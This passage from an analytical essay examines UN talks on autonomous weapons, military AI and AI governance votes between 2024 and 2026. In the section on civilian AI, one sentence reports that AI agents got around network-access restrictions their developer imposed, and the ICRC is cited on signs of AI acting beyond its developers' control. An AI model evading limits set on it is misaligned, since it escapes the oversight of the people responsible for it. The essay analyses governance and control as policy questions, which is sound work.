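They added that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to the machine. Their description excludes any system where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time.

The elements nearly meet the second test of a coalition, an agreed text that names both concerns. They mention bias, and the United States, Russia and China did not block them. They also require that a weapon can be stopped, but this addresses control over only one weapon in one operation, and nothing in the list concerns an uncontrolled war or a wider loss of control. Still, no earlier consensus text accepted by all three governments had dealt with both algorithmic bias and switching off an AI system.

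The experts achieved this partly by leaving out the hardest rules. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC complained they had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law, without agreeing on what any prohibition would cover. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final version, and a ban on targeting people remained unresolved. The fear of escalation requires the first ban, and the dignity argument requires the second.

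### One week in November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with several proposals for what the experts should do next. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a protocol, the convention's term for an added treaty on one type of weapon, within a year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a 2028 deadline, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Members of the Non-Aligned Movement also submitted a paper urging the parties to pursue a binding instrument quickly. The table compares the main proposals with the result, based on 日本時事新聞's reading of the conference papers.

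| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

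Schialer's timetable had the backing of a clear majority early in the week. Diplomats then changed the wording again and again to win over Russia and the United States. Løvold reconstructed the changes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty:

- Thursday evening: the main terms stood in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
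- Friday afternoon: delegates saw a proposal for a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain.
- Friday night: supporters of a treaty retreated to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- About two o'clock on Saturday morning: the mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three: Russia had objected, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

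People who were in Geneva disagree about how much this achieved. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

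The decision gives each side some support. The experts must write, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature" that specifies which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how to carry them out. They will also consider whether that law needs further development. In 2028 they will report and recommend what form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Under their 2023 mandate, they had to produce only elements of an instrument, so writing one is progress. The parties also formally endorsed the September elements.

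The critics are right about the obstacles. The experts must agree unanimously on their text and its legal form, and then the parties must agree as well, so an objecting state has several chances to stop a treaty. The conference could not adopt its own agenda, which Løvold blames on Russia, though no country is named in the official record.

His conclusion that Russia and the United States got what they wanted is a little overstated for the United States. It had asked for an explicitly non-binding document and a final report in 2031, but had to accept a report in 2028 and leave open the possibility of a protocol.

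### What Washington and Moscow resisted

The American government argued in a working paper of 4 November that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about precision is serious, because a weapon that identifies an ambulance better than a frightened soldier does would save lives, but it does not answer the dignity objection, which applies even to a weapon that makes no mistakes. The argument about speed is weaker, because the United States wanted two years more than the seven countries did just to finish a first version.

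Russia said that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and it raised procedural objections. JURIST reports that it also cited its own earlier paper, which called for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Delegates said quietly that the Russian team had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, attributes the great powers' reluctance to rivalry, military advantage and the wish to preserve their status. Creutz adds that conflicts such as those in Ukraine and Gaza have served as testing grounds.

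Japan shares the moral principle but resists a treaty. In a 2024 statement to the UN, its government said that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons with no human involvement and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but it wanted "effective rules" rather than binding ones. The reasoning is that if Russia, China and North Korea stayed out of a binding protocol, it would restrict Japan but not its neighbours.

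The consensus rule also shifted the subject of the text to humanitarian law, which the parties could agree on because each army can say that it already obeys that law. Humanitarian law protects civilians and forbids unnecessary suffering in war, but it barely addresses the risk that a swarm of drones might start a war by accident. It covers the dignity objection only loosely, through an old clause that puts people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule exists. The parties therefore set aside much of what makes the two camps care about autonomous weapons.

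Treaty supporters have other routes. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority (65 or more) agrees, the UN must call a conference open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains. There may be enough votes. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number of supporters at 98, although JURIST describes the same count as including states that are merely open to negotiating. But Russia would surely cite Article 8's requirement that such a conference adopt protocols in the same way as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980.

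Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention. Frustrated by its weak rules on landmines, Canada and its partners negotiated a separate ban, which states signed in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban made landmines much less acceptable. Its limits showed when five European countries that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, left after the invasion of Ukraine. In October 2026, a large majority in the UN General Assembly's First Committee called for the convention's parties to begin negotiating on autonomous weapons. The previous year's draft had asked them only to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

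### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Armies also use AI to sort intelligence, recommend targets and plan operations. If an officer picks each target from a list drawn up by software, the weapon falls outside the description of autonomous weapons used in the Geneva talks, even when the officer has only seconds to look. Bias in the software can then cause deaths even though a human is formally in control.

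The General Assembly took up this wider subject in 2024. In 2025 it authorised a three-day meeting of states for the following year, but the United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against it. American diplomats said the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Kratsios has made the same objection to rules for civilian AI. By July 2026, *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) was describing the UN's discussions as a new forum for international norms.

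Governments have also met outside the UN, in a series of summits on responsible military AI. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign the joint declaration. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations took this as a sign that multilateral talks might become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". His warning applies to the Geneva talks too, because states without the weapons can agree on rules much more easily than states that have them.

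Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of human control as protection against catastrophe. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, told a meeting of Nobel laureates near Rome in July 2026 that AI in nuclear operations would probably raise the risk of miscalculation through "the loss of effective human control". His main concern in the Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) is that faster systems leave people less time to decide, which Singapore's foreign minister also raised in 2023. He quoted the current commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's data analysis.

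The great powers accept the principle of human control more readily for nuclear weapons than for anything else. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and two years later Bessent reported that Xi and Trump had reached a broader understanding about military decisions. Both were political understandings between two leaders. When non-nuclear states brought a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command to the General Assembly in 2025, the United States and Russia opposed it. The United States evidently objects less to human control than to other governments helping to define it.

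The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has tried to work around this. On 22 October 2026 it launched a forum on military AI, meant to bring together governments, companies, academics and campaigners, as part of a centre it had set up that summer. All five major nuclear powers helped pay for the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Robin Geiss, the institute's director, was vague about what the forum would do, but he described the problem in terms that people worried about frontier AI would recognise, saying it was hard to tell "at which point we're actually really losing control". AI has entered early warning and reconnaissance in small steps, none of which looks like handing over a decision.

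The institute also plans guidelines for companies, since their design choices help determine whether a military system is predictable and lawful. The guidelines could matter beyond the armed forces, because a laboratory that learned to document its agents' behaviour for a defence customer could do the same for a civilian regulator. OpenAI and Google both sell AI to the American military. However, the guidelines would be voluntary, and the governments that paid for the centre include the two that resisted a treaty in Geneva.

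### Whether human control extends to civilian AI

The measures the experts agreed on in September would need little rewriting to apply to AI agents. The right-hand column below shows adapted versions, which no government has proposed.

| Measure for an autonomous weapon | Counterpart for an AI agent under test |
|---|---|
| Limit its targets, area and duration | Limit the systems it can reach and how long it runs |
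| Be able to stop or disable it where feasible | Be able to shut down every copy |
| Keep it under responsible human command | Name a person who answers for the test |
| Guard against bias and too much trust in machines | Check its work independently for bias and cheating |

OpenAI restricted its agents' network access in 2026, but the agents got around the restrictions. Such rules would therefore need outside inspection to be of much use, whether in a laboratory or an army.

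Several bodies that have no armies or AI laboratories have already extended the principle of meaningful human control beyond weapons. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body, called on states to keep all AI with far-reaching consequences for people under such control, and wanted that norm written into human rights law. Its call covers welfare systems and frontier models as well as drones. The commission's members are independent experts, though, and their resolution does not bind African governments.

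The ICRC has argued in the opposite direction, from frontier AI to weapons. Its November statement cited signs that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users as a reason to hurry with a treaty, 日本時事新聞 reports. Three days after the conference ended, its president told the Security Council that no weapon or technology should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control", in a speech published by the ICRC (2026). Campaigners from the two camps also reacted to the outcome together, each using some of the other's vocabulary. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that the delay put "civilians and humanity at risk", while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that the weapons "enable atrocities".

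There is little evidence that governments make the same connection. Pakistan comes closest. It has wanted a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, and it told the Geneva conference that the convention's credibility depended on the decision on a mandate. It has also conditionally taken up the idea of pacing frontier AI. Panama, one of the seven sponsors, asked the Security Council in 2025 for both effective human control and independent audits of AI. Brazil, another of the seven, has attacked the power of technology companies but has said little about losing control of their systems.

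The Bletchley Declaration, the one prominent civilian text that mentions unintended issues of control, offers a rough check. Of the seven, only Brazil and Ireland signed it individually, though Austria and Belgium were represented through the European Union. Britain chose the guests, so the others' absence shows little. It is more telling that the United States, China and Israel accepted a warning about control of civilian models in 2023 but refused the declaration on responsible military AI in 2026. Governments seem most willing to support human control of machines they do not expect to use themselves.

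The division between UN bodies makes this easier. If the same model runs a drone and a laboratory's agents, the Geneva experts can discuss only the drone and the Scientific Panel can study only the agents. Different diplomats attend, and disarmament ambassadors in Geneva have no reason to follow a meeting on chatbots. The convention also covers only armed conflict, so a police force or border guard could use an autonomous weapon without breaching a protocol, although digital dehumanisation concerns policing as much as war. But governments would probably never have agreed to set up the Panel and the Dialogue if their mandates had included military secrets.

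The Dialogue's mandate does not prevent states from borrowing ideas from the weapons talks. Austria or Mexico could propose the measures in the right-hand column as rules for civilian agents at the second meeting, in New York in May 2027. Neither country hosts a leading AI laboratory, so they would give up little, as they would under a ban on autonomous weapons. Türkiye would face a harder choice. Its president wants a UN convention on AI, but its companies are among the world's leading makers of armed drones, so it would make a real sacrifice by signing rules for both civilian agents and autonomous weapons.

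## How states voted

The third test of a coalition is whether states vote together on a text that names both present harm and catastrophe. In a recorded vote, the UN publishes each government's choice. Between late 2024 and November 2026, states voted on autonomous weapons, military AI, AI in nuclear command, the members of the Scientific Panel, and a Russian draft about civilian AI.

### Votes on weapons

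Rules on autonomous weapons have the widest support. In late October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A milder resolution had passed the committee a year earlier by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), so overall support did not fall when the sponsors asked for more.

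The gain of seven votes may reflect attendance more than persuasion. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 text that December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). That was eight more votes in favour than in the committee, but eight more delegations voted.

The United States and Russia both voted against the 2025 text and lost heavily, though they could still block a negotiating mandate in Geneva.

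In the 2025 resolution, states voiced concern about an arms race, humanitarian crises, miscalculation and "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts". War through miscalculation belongs to the catastrophe framing, and humanitarian crises are at least close to the present-harm framing. But the passage does not mention dignity or bias, the concerns that brought many campaigners to the subject.

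The United States changed sides in the votes on military AI in general. In 2024 the First Committee approved a text on the subject by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it. In 2025 the United States, Burundi and Israel joined them in opposing a similar resolution. The Arms Control Association connects the US change to President Trump's talk of a race for dominance in AI, and to technology executives who say that even mild international controls threaten their work.

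States were more divided over AI in nuclear command. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. According to a UN press release, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

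This text is almost entirely about catastrophe, yet many developing countries voted for it. About 60 UN members are outside the Group of 77, and five of those voted no. Even if all the others had voted yes, more than 60 of the 118 supporters must have come from the Group of 77. Their support is hard to reconcile with the assumption that poorer states care only about present harm. However, fear of nuclear war is old, and a vote on it does not show what these governments think about losing control of a frontier model.

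### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The Assembly had created the Scientific Panel without a vote, but the United States requested one on the appointment of its members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Particle News' *UN General Assembly appoints 40-member scientific panel on AI after recorded vote*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

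None of the reasons states gave on record concerned a risk from AI. The United States argued that the Panel exceeded the UN's mandate, although two of the appointees were American. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. António Guterres had presented the Panel as a way for all states, whatever their technical capacity, "to engage on an equal footing" (AP, 2026).

Seventy-two of the 193 members did not vote at all, and it is hard to know why. Some may have wanted to avoid offending Washington, while others may have had nobody free to attend. Delegations also miss votes by accident. In a list of Second Committee votes, the UN (2025) notes that Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia said afterwards that they had meant to vote for a text on digital technology.

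### The Russian draft on AI governance

In late November 2026 the Second Committee voted on a Russian draft about the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Its 13 points cover support for the Panel and the Dialogue and would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. Under one point, human rights must be respected throughout the life of an AI system.

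The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Kommersant reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes, relying on the UN's press release, reports 47. The UN's figure is almost certainly right. It brings the number of delegations taking part to 183, and EconoTimes reports that 183 and 184 took part in two other votes at the same session. Kommersant's figure would mean that five delegations took part in those votes but not in the one on AI.

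The full General Assembly has not yet voted on the draft and is due to consider it in December 2026, according to Kommersant. If every state votes the same way there, the draft will pass with 58 per cent of the 136 votes for or against, since abstentions do not count. Texts on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, a requirement the sponsors avoided by leaving out military uses. To reach two-thirds, 35 of the abstainers would have to switch to yes.

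The delegations gave these reasons, as EconoTimes reports them:

| Delegation | Position | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| United Kingdom | Against | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
| European Union, through Ireland | Against | The draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks |
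| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Against | Its objections were mainly procedural |
| Mexico | For | States should respect the mandates that the Assembly gave the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Cuba | For | Developing countries need a meaningful part in creating and using AI and in setting its rules |
| Zambia | Abstained | Developing countries have no secured funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue |

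In response to the procedural complaints, Russia said that its draft duplicated nothing. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictates from a few countries and corporations, and he accused Western states of hiding behind tricks. The state-owned outlet Sputnik titled its story *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Cuba and Chumakov both framed the issue as one of access, though Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council with its own AI industry, is not a typical victim of exclusion.

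Zambia abstained over money, and its delegation did not object to the draft's aims or to Russia. Its explanation is the closest the voting record comes to the argument about scarce diplomats and budgets, though the shortage Zambia described limits its part in the whole discussion, whichever risk comes up. The shortage would also be cheap to fix, because travel grants and a few salaries cost far less than a data centre.

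The draft would have failed by one vote if 23 of the 47 abstainers had voted no. Most Western governments voted against it, so most of the abstainers were probably developing countries, which Russia claimed to speak for.

### Ten states across six votes

The next table tracks ten states across these votes. A dash means that a state voted for a text, abstained or did not vote. The autonomous weapons column uses the 2025 committee vote, which the UN's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives by country.

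| State | Military AI, 2024 | Military AI, 2025 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Nuclear command, 2025 | Scientific Panel, 2026 | Russian draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| China | – | – | – | – | – | Not reported |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against | – | For |
| United Kingdom | – | – | – | Against | – | Against |
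| Canada | – | – | – | – | – | Against |
| Japan | – | – | – | – | – | Against |
| Mexico | – | – | – | – | – | For |
| Paraguay | – | – | – | – | Against | Against |
| Nicaragua | – | – | – | – | – | For |
| Zambia | – | – | – | – | – | Abstained |

Canada, Japan, Mexico, Nicaragua and Zambia, a group that includes middle powers and members of the Non-Aligned Movement, opposed none of the first five texts. The Russian draft then split them three ways. The dashes may make the five look more united than they were, since any of them could have been among the 44 abstainers on nuclear command. Still, none of them voted against the texts on killer robots and nuclear war, while two voted against one on development.

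The United States and Russia both opposed all three weapons texts in 2025 but voted differently on both civilian texts. Britain joined them only on the nuclear command text, where it has its own weapons to protect. The United States changed its position the most, from supporting the military AI text in 2024 to opposing every later text after a change of president. China, the other country with frontier AI labs, opposed none of the first five texts, which fits its public support for the UN's role.

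Bloc membership would have been a poor guide to either vote on the civilian texts. Paraguay, which belongs to the Group of 77 and has no frontier AI laboratory, voted with the United States on both. Nicaragua, also in the Group of 77, co-sponsored the draft that Paraguay opposed.

### Disagreement over risk, or over sponsor and forum

Governments might have split because they fear different things. If so, we would expect their objections to be about risks, and each government to vote the same way on similar wording whoever proposes it. They might instead have split over who sponsored a text, which body was considering it and what it authorised the UN to do. In that case, we would expect their objections to be about procedure, and the same government might accept an idea from one sponsor and reject it from another.

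The Russian draft fits the second explanation much better. None of the objections that EconoTimes reports refers to present harm or catastrophe. The American objection concerns the draft's content, but it is about fairness between technologies. The human rights point is even stronger evidence, because nearly the same sentence appears in the US-led resolution of March 2024, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. The votes of Norway and Switzerland on the Russian draft therefore don't show that they oppose human rights in AI.

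The history of the Panel and the Dialogue also suggests that a text's sponsor affects how states vote. Costa Rica and Spain, a developing country and a European one, led the negotiations that created both bodies, and no state called for a vote. The European Union welcomed them at the time as future "valuable tools" for the UN's work on AI, according to a UN press release. Only two states opposed the appointment of the Panel's members in February 2026. In November, 57 opposed a text that supported both bodies, and the most obvious change was that Russia had written it. The sponsor may not explain the whole difference, because the draft also touched on other UN talks, and some governments might have objected to that part whoever sponsored it.

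Procedural reasons can also be a polite cover, as Chumakov alleged, since a government that didn't want to share its technology could complain about mandates instead of saying so. But if access to technology had been the real dispute, developing countries should have backed the draft as a bloc, and they did not. At most 76 of the 79 votes in favour came from the Group of 77, because Russia, Belarus and Mexico do not belong to it. More than 55 of its members therefore abstained, voted no or stayed away. In the same session, a draft on international trade, on which the group usually negotiates as one, won 134 votes.

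American votes are particularly weak evidence of views on AI. On 24 November the United States opposed several of the nine development texts that the Second Committee put to a vote, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). A year earlier, it and Argentina were the only states to vote against the committee's general text on digital technology. A government that votes no this often is objecting to the UN's work in general, and it would probably vote the same way on AI if nobody had ever warned of extinction or bias.

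Neither fear nor sponsorship accounts well for the vote on nuclear command. Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution even though they had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, the safeguard it demanded. The burden of compliance fits the vote better, since most of the opponents would have had to comply with the demand and most of the supporters would not. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic are exceptions, because they voted against the resolution but have no nuclear weapons.

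Russia appears to want military AI discussed in Geneva, where it can block a decision, and civilian AI in the Assembly, where it can gather votes against the West. In a 2025 statement to the First Committee, Russia said it "attaches great importance" to military uses of AI, but it then voted against the resolutions on them. It had also told the Security Council to leave AI to other bodies.

### What a vote leaves out

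When the Assembly adopts a text without a vote, it means only that nobody asked for one, and the record contains no list of supporters. A delegation that dislikes the text can keep quiet, perhaps because it expects to lose or because the sponsor is an ally. eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that more than 120 states backed the American resolution of March 2024 as co-sponsors or supporters. Its adoption does not show whether the other 70 or so agreed with it.

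A single government can end such a consensus. The First Committee approved a yearly resolution on illegal trade in small arms without a vote from 2022 to 2025. In October 2026 the resolution went to a vote and passed by 178 to 1, with no abstentions and only the United States against, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). If nobody had asked for a vote on the Scientific Panel, its members might have taken office with no recorded vote to analyse, and Ukraine could have expressed its doubts only in a speech.

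States can vote for the same resolution for different reasons. One government may support a resolution on autonomous weapons because it considers killing by machine an insult to human dignity, and another because it fears an accidental war. A third may vote yes because its regional group decided to, and a fourth because it sells no such weapons and has nothing to lose. Few delegations explain their votes. On a 2025 text about a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, 177 states voted and four gave explanations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

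Abstentions are also hard to interpret. Scoring a yes as 1, an abstention as 0.5 and a no as 0 would place Zambia halfway between Russia and the United States, although Zambia's complaint was about money and resembled neither side's argument.

Separate votes on single paragraphs would be a better test. Under UN rules, any delegation can ask for one, and states often do so in the First Committee. If a resolution contained one paragraph on discrimination by AI systems and another on loss of control, recorded votes on each would show which governments supported both and which supported only one.
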